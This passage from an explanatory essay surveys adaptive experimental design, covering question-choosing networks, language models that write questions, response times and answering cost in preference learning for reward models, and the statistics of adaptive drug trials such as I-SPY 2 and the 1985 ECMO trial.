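The method also has restrictions that matter for preference learning. It needs questions that can vary continuously, as R and D do, but a developer choosing among pairs of chatbot responses has a fixed list. Later methods based on reinforcement learning are better suited to such lists. The method further assumes that, for a person with given k and α, each answer is independent of the others, so it does not account for people getting tired or changing their standards during the session.

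### When the answer model is wrong

All the information gains in the table come from simulated people who answer exactly as the model assumes, which real people may not do. Suppose a participant always takes the money today because they don't trust the experimenter to pay later. The model can represent this only as extreme impatience. The network will keep varying amounts and delays because none of its questions can test for distrust, and the session may end with a precise but wrong estimate of k.

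The same error would occur with Badapted, because it uses the same model to interpret answers. Training in advance adds a further risk, which Hedman and colleagues call "double reliance on the generative model". The model simulates the people the network learns from, and it also determines which sessions count as informative. The network does receive real answers during a session, but it has not learned a sensible response to answers unlike any in its training.

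Hedman and colleagues tested this on source finding by moving the sources away from the positions assumed likely in training. As the mismatch grew, DAD's information gain fell to almost zero. The formula linking a source's position to the measurements stayed correct, so the result gives little evidence about cases like the distrustful participant, where the formula itself is wrong.

Their remedy, Step-DAD, moves some computation back into the session. After several answers, it infers what they imply about this person, then trains the network further on simulated people who fit those inferences. When the sources were in unexpected places, Step-DAD still gained information, while DAD gained almost none.

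Refining the policy for each person also helped when the assumptions were right. In the money test, 1,000 extra training steps after the tenth question raised the total gain from 6.9 to 9.7 bits. Those steps are only 1% of the original training, but they must be repeated for each person, so after 100 people they add up to as many steps as the original training.

The person may also have to wait while the network is refined. Hedman and colleagues timed the refinement only in source finding, where about a minute of computation brought a significant gain. If someone takes 10 seconds to answer each money question, Step-DAD gains more information per second than the original network as long as its pause lasts less than about 80 seconds. The person could instead spend that time answering eight more questions from the original network, but these would probably add little. When Hedman and colleagues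 extended sessions to 40 questions, the last 24 yielded only about 1.4 bits in total without refinement, compared with 6.1 bits when they refined the network after questions 8 and 16. They had trained the original network only for 20-question sessions, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Learning from previous respondents

DAD chooses questions but leaves the interpretation of the answers to a separate calculation. *JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2025) trains networks for both tasks together. One network summarises the session so far, a second chooses the next question, and a third can produce an approximate set of beliefs after every answer. This removes another slow step, but the networks still learn from simulated answers.

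*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dependence on prior assumptions. Its system, IMBUE, can use earlier respondents' answers without retraining. A filter compares each earlier respondent with the current one, based on the current respondent's answers so far, and ignores those who are not similar. Before the current respondent's first answer, the filter has no basis for comparison, so it ignores all earlier respondents.

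They tested IMBUE on simulated people who compared two baskets of goods and marked their preference on a sliding scale, so each answer could carry more than one bit. After ten questions, IMBUE had gained about 19.4 bits without any earlier respondents, 20.1 with five similar ones and 19.0 with five unrelated ones. Adding information from earlier respondents did much more harm to DAD, a network that had not trained with it. DAD's gain fell from 16.6 bits to 7.4 even when the earlier respondents were similar.

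Most of IMBUE's robustness came from training on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant respondents, and from how it encodes them. With five unrelated respondents, removing the filter lowered the gain by only about a quarter of a bit. Training was long, at 250,000 rounds. IMBUE assumes that people's answers follow the same kind of formula as in training, so it corrects poor guesses about a person's preferences more readily than mistaken assumptions about how people express their preferences.

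### Language models that write the questions

Many useful questions can't be reduced to two numbers such as R and D. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write such questions. In the game 20 Questions, the model first lists possible solutions and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then writes several candidate questions and predicts how each would be answered for every remaining solution. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

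In one example, the player is trying to identify a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European yields 0.80 bits of information, while asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal yields 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if the player knew who he was.

Across several language models and kinds of target, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions. It also improved film recommendations, even when the model predicting the answers differed from the one giving them.

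BED-LLM needs no special training, but it has to do its computation between questions. With 20 possible solutions and ten candidate questions, the language model must make 200 predictions before it can ask a question, and it must check the solutions against earlier answers. Its predictions also serve as the answer model, and they are imperfect. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident in a few possibilities and often suggest solutions that contradict what the person has already said. BED-LLM therefore checks each suggestion against the earlier answers and gives equal weight to those that pass.

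## Information per second of human time

Some questions take longer to answer than others, so a system that needs fewer answers can still take more of people's time. The calculations so far have mostly assumed equal answer times. One remedy is to choose questions by their information rate, defined here as the expected information gain per second of answering. This requires knowing how long each kind of question takes to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people answering questions about words.

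### Labelling, picking and ranking

Their system learns which words people find positive, such as "healthy", and which they find negative, such as "scary". It can ask three kinds of question:

- Labelling: is this word positive or negative?
- Picking: which word in this list is the most positive (or the most negative), and is that word positive or negative?
- Ranking: put the whole list in order, then mark where the positive words end.

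A picked word needs its own label because the most positive word in a gloomy list may still be negative.

The number of possible answers limits how much information each question can provide. Labelling has two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit. Picking from four words has eight, or three bits. Ranking four words has 120, because there are 24 orders and five places to put the dividing mark, and this gives a maximum of 6.9 bits. (The paper's table gives 4.3 bits, which does not match its own formula.)

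To learn from these answers, the system needs a model of how people produce them. The system starts from word2vec, which turns each word into 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. It learns a weight for each number, and a word's score, s, is the weighted sum plus a constant. Words with scores above zero count as positive. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that people's average ratings of words rise roughly linearly with this score, so comparisons between words can help fit the same weights as labels do.

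In the model, the chance of a positive label rises with the score along the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry formula. For picking the most positive word, the chance of choosing word i is

P(i) = e^(k sᵢ) / (sum of e^(k sⱼ) over all the words in the list)

where k measures how sharply people distinguish between scores. With two words and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula itself. The model treats a ranking as a series of picks, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on, and multiplies their probabilities.

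### The fewest answers did not take the least time

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 101 people online and timed them picking from and ranking lists of two to eight words. For a list of n words, the average times in seconds were close to

picking: 4.01 + 0.63n

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n

An extra word adds little time to picking, because people only have to read it, but it adds more to ranking, because they also have to find its place among the others.

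The study simulated the learning by drawing answers from existing word ratings, including the spread in those ratings, and counted how many answers the system needed to classify 75% of words correctly. Multiplying those counts by the answering times gives the total human time. The last column gives the results when the system chooses words at random instead of by information gain.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes | Minutes with random words |
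|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 | over 145 |
| Pick from four | 6.5 | 468 | 51 | 76 |
| Rank four | 17.3 | 191 | 55 | 91 |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling but takes only 42% less time. Picking needs more than twice as many answers as ranking but finishes about four minutes sooner. That gap is too small to rely on, since the counts are averages of ten runs, and rounder figures elsewhere in the paper would put the two within about two minutes of each other. Labelling takes much longer than either. Choosing the words well matters about as much as choosing the kind of question, since ranking random words takes almost as long as labelling carefully chosen ones.

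The labelling time is the least well-supported number in the table. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed only picking and ranking, and 4.37 seconds equals the average of what their two formulas give for a list of one word. A real labelling question involves no list and only one decision, so people might answer it much faster. If they took less than 2.3 seconds, labelling would give more information per second than either picking or ranking.

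Ranking also produced more unusable data. The researchers included five questions of each kind with obvious answers and discarded the data of anyone who got one wrong. They kept 83 of the 101 participants for picking but only 63 for ranking. A buyer who paid everyone but used only the answers of those who passed would pay for about 62 minutes of picking or 88 minutes of ranking, so picking is clearly better. The simulation doesn't account for unusable data because its rankings always match the sampled ratings.

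### Where the 57% saving comes from

The paper reports that choosing questions by information rate cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with labelling. The table shows smaller reductions in time, 47% for picking and 42% for ranking, but it covers only four-word lists, and the rule can also vary the list length.

Recalculating the information gain of every kind of question before each query would take a lot of computation. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues noticed that the ratios between these gains stay about the same throughout learning, so they estimated the ratios once, from a few runs, and divided them by the answering times. They could then choose one kind of question for the whole session.

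For picking, lists of three words had the highest rate. The system learns more from each answer when people pick from ten words, but in the simulation its error fell more slowly per minute. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list considered, and ranking ten words had the highest rate of either method. Ranking ten words takes about 2.5 times as long as ranking four but can provide up to 25 bits, 3.7 times as many.

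The 57% reduction therefore applies to rankings of ten. The paper does not show the calculation, but the figure is plausible. It would cut the 95 minutes of labelling to about 41, which is enough time for 56 rankings of ten words. Only 52 would be needed to replace the 191 rankings of four if the number of rankings needed fell in proportion to the maximum information in each.

However, nobody in the study ranked ten words. The estimate of 43.8 seconds per ranking extrapolates from a straight line fitted to times for lists of two to eight words. A curve based on the square of the list's length fitted those times only slightly worse, and it predicts 51.7 seconds, which would reduce the saving to about 49%. The rule also favours ranking four words over picking from four, although picking does slightly better in the table's totals. The rule maximises information about the weights, which need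 not translate exactly into accuracy.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the system learned which landscape photographs people find beautiful. The system reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer answers when it learned from rankings of four photographs instead of labels. This would save time if ranking four photographs took less than about six times as long as judging one, but they did not time anyone on this task.

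Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, applies the same principle to engineering design, where a system tries to find the design that best suits someone's priorities. It can ask which of two designs the person prefers, or how much one feature would have to change to make the two equally good. The second question is worth asking only if

information gain of the adjustment / information gain of the choice > cost of the adjustment / cost of the choice

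Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took about 15% more time and effort than choices, so an adjustment needs to be only about 15% more informative to be as efficient as a choice. In Burnat's own simulations, the best mixture of question types depended on the problem. The system used simple choices for 80% of its questions on an easy problem and 65% on a hard one.

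### What a quick answer reveals

How long a person takes to answer can also show how strong their preference is. Someone who instantly picks an apple over a pear probably has a stronger preference than someone who hesitates before making the same choice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses response times to learn more from each comparison.

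They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. While a person compares two options, evidence builds up in their mind. It drifts towards the better option at a rate u, the strength of the preference, but random fluctuations also push it back and forth. After t seconds, the evidence is

E(t) = u × t + random fluctuation

The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches a threshold a, and the second if it reaches −a. A cautious person has a high threshold, and so takes longer but chooses more consistently. The response time also includes a fixed period, called the non-decision time, for taking in the question and making the response.

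Without the times, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with 2au as the difference between the two scores. With them, there is a simple way to recover u. Record the choice, c, as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. At the moment of decision, the evidence equals a × c, because it has just reached one of the thresholds. The random fluctuations average out to zero, so the average evidence at that moment also equals u times the average decision time. Therefore

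a × E[c] = u × E[t]

and so

E[c] / E[t] = u / a

Dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives the strength of the preference, u, up to a constant factor. If u is a weighted sum of the differences between the options' features, as in the robot experiments, so is this ratio, and a system can find the weights by ordinary linear regression. It does not need to know a, because a scales all the weights equally and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

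The table shows the model's predictions for someone with a threshold of 1. Precision measures how much one answer helps to estimate u. It equals one over the variance the answer would leave if it were typical of a large sample.

| Preference strength, u | Chance of choosing the favourite | Average decision time (seconds) | Precision from the choice alone | Precision from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
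| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Ten choices would rarely distinguish a preference strength of 2 from a strength of 4, because the person would usually pick the same option all ten times, but the decision times differ by a factor of two. In the last column, precision equals decision time, so each second of deciding adds the same precision however strong the preference is. With choices alone, a second spent on the strongest preference in the table adds less than 1% as much.

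Recording answering times changes which questions are worth asking. A system that learns from choices alone needs close comparisons, which take people longest to answer. With answering times, it can also learn from lopsided comparisons, which people answer quickly. Very quick answers are still a slightly inefficient use of people's time, because the non-decision time is the same for every question.

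### Spending a budget of seconds

Li and colleagues test this on the problem of finding a person's favourite among a set of options before a fixed number of seconds runs out. Their method works in phases:

1. Divide the available seconds equally among the phases, keeping a small reserve in each.
2. Work out how often to ask each question in order to distinguish the remaining options as reliably as possible.
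3. Draw questions at random in those proportions until the phase's time runs out.
4. For each question, divide the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times, then estimate the weights by linear regression.
5. Keep the options with the highest estimated values, for example the top half, and start the next phase.

The version without answering times differs only in the fourth step, where it fits the weights to the choices by logistic regression. Earlier methods of this type set in advance how many times to ask each question. That doesn't work here because nobody knows how long each answer will take.

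Li and colleagues used three existing datasets in which people chose between foods. In one, 42 people compared gambles, each offering an equal chance of two foods. In another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a reference snack, answering every question ten times. In the third, 39 people compared pairs of snacks. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's data, then used the fitted model to simulate that person's answers in 300 sessions for each method and budget.

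In all three datasets, using choices and response times together identified the wrong favourite less often than using choices alone. A third method, which used only choices but concentrated on close comparisons, did worst. Its close comparisons have to be predicted in advance, and people take longer to answer them. Li and colleagues also tried using the whole response time, without subtracting the non-decision time, which made little difference.

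These results have the same weakness as the policies trained in advance on simulated people. The same drift-diffusion model generated the answers and supplied the formula for interpreting them. The datasets give the simulated people realistic tastes and caution, but they do not test whether the formula works on real answering times.

The fitted values give a rough check on the time for labelling a word. A person with the average threshold and non-decision time in the 17-snack dataset would average at most about 1.6 seconds per answer. If people could label words that fast, 1,310 labels would take about 35 minutes, less than any of the totals for picking or ranking. An online form is probably slower than a laboratory keyboard, but the gap is a good reason to time the simplest question as well as the more complex ones.

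### Chatbot answers take longer to read than to judge

People recognise a snack quickly but may need minutes to read two chatbot responses. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested answering times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses. The method sorts comparisons into groups, for example by annotator and text length. It assumes only that quicker answers within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it does not need the drift-diffusion model. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the comparisons that people answered faster.

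With simulated answering times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It performed poorly with the real times from MultiPref, and Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset. They suggested that the annotation process may explain this, because the recorded times also included rating the strength of each preference and justifying it.

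Agreement between annotators worked better. Each comparison in MultiPref has four annotations, and treating unanimous preferences as stronger raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched ordinary training on that test with about 30% fewer comparisons. This helps if the four annotations already exist, but a project that would otherwise collect one label per comparison would need about 2.8 times as many labels in total.

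Reading time may be an even bigger obstacle than the extra questions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses. If reading took 400 of those seconds and varied by 10% from one pair to the next, that 40-second variation would be enough to hide a difference of several seconds in how long people hesitate. Reading and deciding also overlap, since someone may stop reading a response carefully once it is obviously worse. The drift-diffusion model does not account for this overlap because it treats non-decision time as fixed.

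Distraction creates a similar problem. A person who answers the phone halfway through a question appears to have a very weak preference. The text-span researchers dropped unusually long and short times for this reason, and Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to detect lapses of attention. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye behaviour as feedback. In a check with 30 prompts, human judges preferred a language model trained with these signals to one trained with a reward model that only read the text. This suggests that behaviour during reading could be more useful than the total time, though 30 prompts is not much evidence.

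Differences between people matter most when a system pools their answers. If six people in ten slightly prefer one response and the other four strongly prefer the alternative, a count of choices favours the first response, but the average strength of preference may favour the second. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that answering times can be used to recover this average under the drift-diffusion model, even if each person answers only one question anonymously. Li and colleagues' method, by contrast, relies on averages over repeated answers.

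They also tested their method on real choices by 98 people between money today and a larger sum later. Its estimate of the average preference had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the reference estimate, compared with 0.993–0.994 for choices alone, so the practical gain is small. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but in Li and colleagues' data on food gambles, the fitted thresholds ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. When a person likes two options equally, the model's average decision time is the square of the threshold, so the least cautious person would take about half a second and the most cautious about six. Pooling their data could easily make a cautious person's slow choices look like indifference.

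The same person's threshold may also change during a session. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes to answer all 50 questions, but the totals calculated from their answering times run from 51 to 95 minutes. Tired people may slow down or make more mistakes, and ranking ten words is probably more tiring than labelling one. If people slow down, each answer takes more of their time, and a system that infers preference strength from answering time will also estimate that their preferences are weakening. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' model ignores fatigue, and they suggest that future work adapt the questions to the person's state.

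Judgments of chatbot responses are unstable even without fatigue. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If every comparison were equally difficult, this would mean that each answer matched a stable preference about 80% of the time, so a choice between two responses could provide at most 0.28 bits. People were less consistent when they had called a response "slightly better" rather than "much better". An extra click to record the strength of a preference may therefore be a simpler signal than response time, although such ratings brought no statistically significant gain in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment.

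The argument for asking richer questions applies to long texts better than the argument for timing the answers. In the text-span study, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than those who just chose a response, because reading was the slow part and they had already done it. The researchers built new examples from the disliked passages, so each annotated pair yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs. These pairs overlap in content, so together they are probably not worth ten times as much as a single choice, but they need to be worth only 9% more to justify the extra time.

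Ranking could benefit in the same way. Three separate comparisons of long responses require six readings and yield at most three bits, while ranking four responses requires four readings and yields up to 4.6 bits. But people may have to reread the responses to keep all four in mind, and none of these studies timed anyone ranking long texts.

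## An adaptive drug trial: I-SPY 2

People in the experiments described so far answered each question in seconds or minutes. In I-SPY 2, a trial of breast cancer drugs that ran from 2010 to 2022, each answer took five or six months and came from a woman with a dangerous tumour. When answers are this slow and matter this much to the people giving them, it is worth using a lot of computation to decide what to try next.

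Researchers running a conventional drug trial decide before it starts how many patients to enrol and what share will get each treatment. In an adaptive trial, these numbers may change after interim analyses, which are planned looks at the results before the trial ends. The changes must follow rules fixed beforehand, so those improvised after a surprising result do not count. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline published by the US regulator, the FDA, uses essentially this definition. The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules.

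### From diagnosis to result

*Adaptive Randomization of Neratinib in Early Breast Cancer* (Park, Liu et al., 2016) describes how the trial worked for one drug. Every patient started with 12 weekly doses of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. Patients in an experimental arm, a group assigned to the same new treatment, also took a new drug during those 12 weeks. All patients then had four cycles of two older chemotherapy drugs, followed by surgery. A patient had a pathologic complete response (pCR) if pathologists found no cancer left in the breast or lymph nodes. The researchers compared drugs by their pCR rates.

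Before treatment, laboratories tested each tumour for HER2 (a protein that drives some cancers) and hormone receptors, and measured the activity of 70 genes to place the tumour in one of two risk groups. The three tests each had two possible results, so there were eight subtypes.

One patient in five went to the control arm and received standard treatment. For the others, a computer picked an experimental drug at random, with odds that depended on how likely each drug was to beat standard treatment in that patient's subtype. If one drug had a 90% chance and another had a 30% chance, and the odds were proportional to those chances, three patients would get the first drug for every one who got the second. In another subtype, the odds could favour the second drug.

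The odds would be out of date if they depended only on surgical results, because the neratinib arm and its controls together enrolled about six women a month and around 30 were usually still waiting for surgery. Radiologists therefore scanned each tumour by MRI before treatment, after three weeks, between the two stages of chemotherapy and before surgery. Changes in tumour volume gave an early estimate of each woman's chance of a pCR, much as an AI judge can supply a provisional label before a person does. The final analysis used the surgical results.

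Experimental drugs left the trial in one of three ways. After each update, the computer calculated the drug's chance of success in a hypothetical phase 3 trial, the larger kind that confirms whether a drug works, for each of ten overlapping groups of patients, such as everyone with a HER2-positive tumour. The hypothetical trial had 300 patients, split equally between the drug and standard treatment. A drug "graduated" if the chance reached 85% in any group, and the researchers dropped it if the chance fell below 10% in all ten. Otherwise, it left after 120 patients.

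### The neratinib result

Neratinib blocks HER2 and related proteins. Between March 2010 and January 2013, the trial assigned 127 women to neratinib and 84 to the control arm. The analysis included 115 and 78 of them, respectively. Controls with HER2-positive tumours received trastuzumab, the standard HER2 drug, so the trial tested neratinib as a replacement for trastuzumab in HER2-positive patients. The table gives the estimated pCR rates, with 95% probability intervals in brackets.

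| Tumour type | Neratinib | Control | Chance neratinib is better | Predicted chance of phase 3 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive, hormone-negative | 56% (37–73) | 33% (11–54) | 95% | 79% |
| HER2-positive, hormone-positive | 30% (18–44) | 17% (3–32) | 91% | 65% |
| HER2-negative, hormone-negative | 38% (22–50) | 31% (15–46) | 77% | 40% |
| HER2-negative, hormone-positive | 14% (3–25) | 16% (5–27) | 42% | 14% |
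| All patients | 33% (24–40) | 23% (14–33) | 93% | 48% |

Neratinib graduated in the first group. As the odds of assignment shifted, the drug went mostly to the women it seemed to help. Of those who took it, 57% had HER2-positive tumours, compared with 28% of the controls. It also had more side effects. Severe diarrhoea affected 38% of the women who took it and 4% of the controls.

The 79% in the table is lower than it would be if the two pCR rates were known exactly. If the true rates were 56% and 33%, a 300-patient trial would succeed about 98% of the time. But the intervals are wide, and the true difference could be much smaller than 23 percentage points. The difference observed in the later trial would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates and chance variation in the later trial, the observed difference would be centred on 23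 points with a standard deviation of about 15, so it would exceed 11 points nearly four times in five. This agrees with Park and colleagues' figure.

The predicted chance was at least 85% when neratinib graduated and fell to 79% once the remaining patients had surgery. Park and colleagues had set a high threshold because they expected that such a fall might happen. The drug also had ten chances to graduate because it was tested in ten groups, and the best of ten results is likely to be partly luck.

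### What happened to the graduates

Testing the 79% forecast was no longer useful because standard treatment before surgery had changed to pertuzumab with trastuzumab. Park and colleagues therefore planned a phase 3 trial that would combine neratinib with those two drugs instead of comparing it with trastuzumab alone.

In 2017, the US regulator approved neratinib for women who had already had surgery and trastuzumab, based on a separate trial called ExteNET. In ExteNET, the drug mainly benefited women with hormone-positive tumours, and European regulators approved it only for them. In I-SPY 2, neratinib had shown its strongest result in hormone-negative tumours. The two trials do not contradict each other, because they used neratinib at different stages of treatment and measured different outcomes, but a drug that works well for a subtype in one setting may not do so in another.

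Another treatment that graduated from I-SPY 2 had a clearer test. It combined veliparib with carboplatin, an older chemotherapy drug, for tumours with neither HER2 nor hormone receptors. NEJM Journal Watch gives estimated pCR rates of 51% with the combination and 26% without it, and an 88% predicted chance of phase 3 success. In BrighTNess, a phase 3 trial reported in 2018, the pCR rates were 53% with both drugs and 31% with neither. The forecast was right about the combination. But women who received carboplatin without veliparib had a rate of 58%, so veliparib had apparently contributed nothing. I-SPY 2 could not have shown this, because it had no arm that received carboplatin without veliparib.

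### Why looking early has a price

Suppose a drug has no effect. If researchers test it once, at the end of the trial, at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they test at the same level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. With five separate trials, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23%. It is lower for five tests within one trial because each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

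The usual correction is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians measure the evidence by z, the difference between the arms divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using one stricter threshold at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For look k of five, it is

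2.04 × √(5/k)

The table converts both sets of thresholds into p-values. A result counts as significant if its p-value is below the figure shown.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Chance of any false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

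Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that reaches the end with a p-value of 0.03 has failed. The same result would succeed under O'Brien and Fleming's method, which almost never stops a trial at the first look. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial with Pocock's thresholds must plan for up to about 21% more patients than a trial with a single test, compared with about 3% more for O'Brien and Fleming's. If the drug works, either trial will often stop well before reaching its maximum enrolment.

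Even with corrected thresholds, trials that stop early for success tend to exaggerate the drug's effect, because they tend to stop when the results are unusually good. ICH's experts recommend special estimation methods to reduce this bias. Stopping early because a drug looks useless can end the testing of a drug that works.

### Simulating the trial before it starts

I-SPY 2 had no ready-made table of thresholds. The researchers updated their results continually, tested ten groups and changed the odds of assignment along the way. They used a Bayesian method, in which the computer, like the robots described earlier, kept a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and updated it with each result. Many Bayesians argue that the probability a drug works, given the data, does not depend on how often anyone checked the results. But checking more often gives a useless drug more chances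 to cross the 85% threshold, and regulators want to know how often that would happen.

Statisticians use simulation to find out how a design this complicated will perform. They invent a drug that does nothing, generate patients one by one, apply the trial's rules and record whether the drug graduates. After many repetitions, the share of trials in which it graduates is the false-positive rate. They repeat this for other scenarios, such as useful drugs, drugs that work in only one subtype and slow enrolment, then adjust the thresholds until the design performs acceptably.

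ICH's experts suggest that estimating a false-positive rate may take 100,000 or more simulated trials for each scenario. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated trials would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 would reduce it to 0.07.

Simulating 20 scenarios 100,000 times each, at one second per simulated trial, would take one machine 23 days, or 100 machines less than six hours. At the $25 a day that Christiano and colleagues paid for a machine in 2017, this would cost about $580. If each simulated trial took a minute, it would cost about $35,000. Both sums are small compared with the millions of dollars a cancer trial costs. The neratinib arm took almost three years to enrol, so a design that avoids even one wasted month would justify a long simulation.

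The simulations cover only the situations the designers think of. No team can simulate every combination of response rates, dropout rates and trends that could occur with a useless drug. ICH's experts ask for extra justification when the case for a design depends on simulation.

### The case for shifting the odds

Stopping rules limit how many patients get an inferior treatment. Raising the odds that new patients are assigned to the treatments doing better can reduce that number further while the trial continues. Berry, a statistician who helped lead I-SPY 2, has promoted such designs since the 1970s. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) argues that treating patients in a trial effectively is as important as effectively treating those who come after it.

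Berry models the choice of treatment for each patient as a bandit problem. There are two treatments, and each one's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each patient's result is known before the next patient arrives. With 100 patients, assigning treatments without using the results gives an average success rate of 50%. The best possible strategy raises this to 64.9%, and knowing the better treatment from the start would give 66.7%.

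The best strategy sometimes gives up a little success now to learn something useful for later. Suppose there are four patients and the first treatment has succeeded once and failed once. Both treatments have a 50% chance of success for the third patient. The untried treatment is the better choice, because its result will be more useful for deciding which one to give the fourth.

Much simpler rules can achieve most of this benefit, however. In the 100-patient problem, a doctor could split the first 12 patients equally between the treatments, then give the other 88 whichever treatment had done better. The average success rate would be 62.6%. The benefit would also be smaller in real trials, because new drugs are seldom as different from standard treatment as these assumptions imply, and results take months to arrive.

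In 2011, the statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin made a broader version of this criticism. They simulated two-arm trials and concluded that shifting the odds gave patients little or no benefit and provided less information than an equal split. Defenders reply that the method helps more when a trial compares several drugs in several subtypes, as I-SPY 2 did, because there are more poor combinations to avoid.

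### Drift and uneven arms

ICH's experts consider drift perhaps the most serious problem with shifting the odds. Patients who join late in a trial may do better than those who joined early because general care has improved or doctors are referring healthier people. If the odds have also shifted towards a new drug, more of the later patients receive it, and the drug gets credit for the improvement.

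Suppose a drug is no better than the standard treatment, and both have a response rate of 20% in the first half of a trial and 40% in the second. The researchers assign 50 patients to each treatment in the first half. The drug happens to do better early on, so they assign 80 patients to it and 20 to standard treatment in the second half. On average, 42 of the 130 patients on the drug would respond (32%), compared with 18 of the 70 on standard treatment (26%). The drug would appear better overall, even though the response rates were the same in each half.

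Comparing patients only with others who enrolled at about the same time removes this error. ICH's experts suggest changing the odds at only one or a few interim analyses, then combining the results from each stage with weights fixed in advance. They also mention re-randomisation tests, which compare the actual result with those that would have occurred if the same procedure had assigned the patients differently. These tests can have less power to detect a real effect than tests in a trial with fixed odds.

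I-SPY 2 reduced the risk by comparing neratinib only with controls who enrolled during the same period. Drift could still occur within that period, which lasted almost three years. The model Park and colleagues describe adjusts for the three tumour tests, but they do not list enrolment date among its variables.

Uneven arms also waste information, because the smaller arm limits the precision of the comparison. When results vary equally in both arms, the variance of the difference is proportional to

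1/n₁ + 1/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in each arm. A trial with 90 patients in one arm and 30 in the other is only as precise as one with 45 in each, so the imbalance wastes the equivalent of 30 patients. In I-SPY 2, 65 women with HER2-positive tumours took neratinib and 22 were controls. By the same formula, those 87 women provided about as much information as 66 split evenly. The loss was smaller for the trial as a whole, because the same controls could also serve for other drugs tested at the time. Reserving a fifth of all patients for the control arm also stopped it from shrinking to almost nothing.

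A trial without that protection became the standard cautionary example. In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues published a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborn babies whose lungs were failing. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The researchers assigned treatments as if drawing balls from an urn, which began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. When a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and when a baby died, they added one for the other treatment.

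The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and the next ten babies all received ECMO and survived, bringing the total to 11 survivors out of 11. Many doctors were unconvinced, since the only baby given conventional treatment might have been the sickest. By the formula above, the 12 babies provided about as much information as four babies split evenly between the two treatments.

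A British trial published in 1996 found that ECMO saved lives. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment. In the 1985 trial, only one baby had received the worse treatment, but the result did not settle the question, so researchers later assigned many more babies to conventional treatment. Guaranteeing the control arm a minimum share of babies, or splitting the first few dozen equally, might have produced convincing evidence sooner.

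### The regulators' position

ICH's experts accept adaptive designs for confirmatory trials but want the adaptations to be few, simple and clearly justified. They consider a well-planned rule for stopping early relatively safe. Researchers who want to change patients' odds of getting each treatment during the trial must explain how they will deal with drift and control false positives. The experts discourage rules that assign treatments without randomness, such as repeating a treatment after every success and switching after every failure, because doctors can predict the next assignment and may choose patients accordingly.

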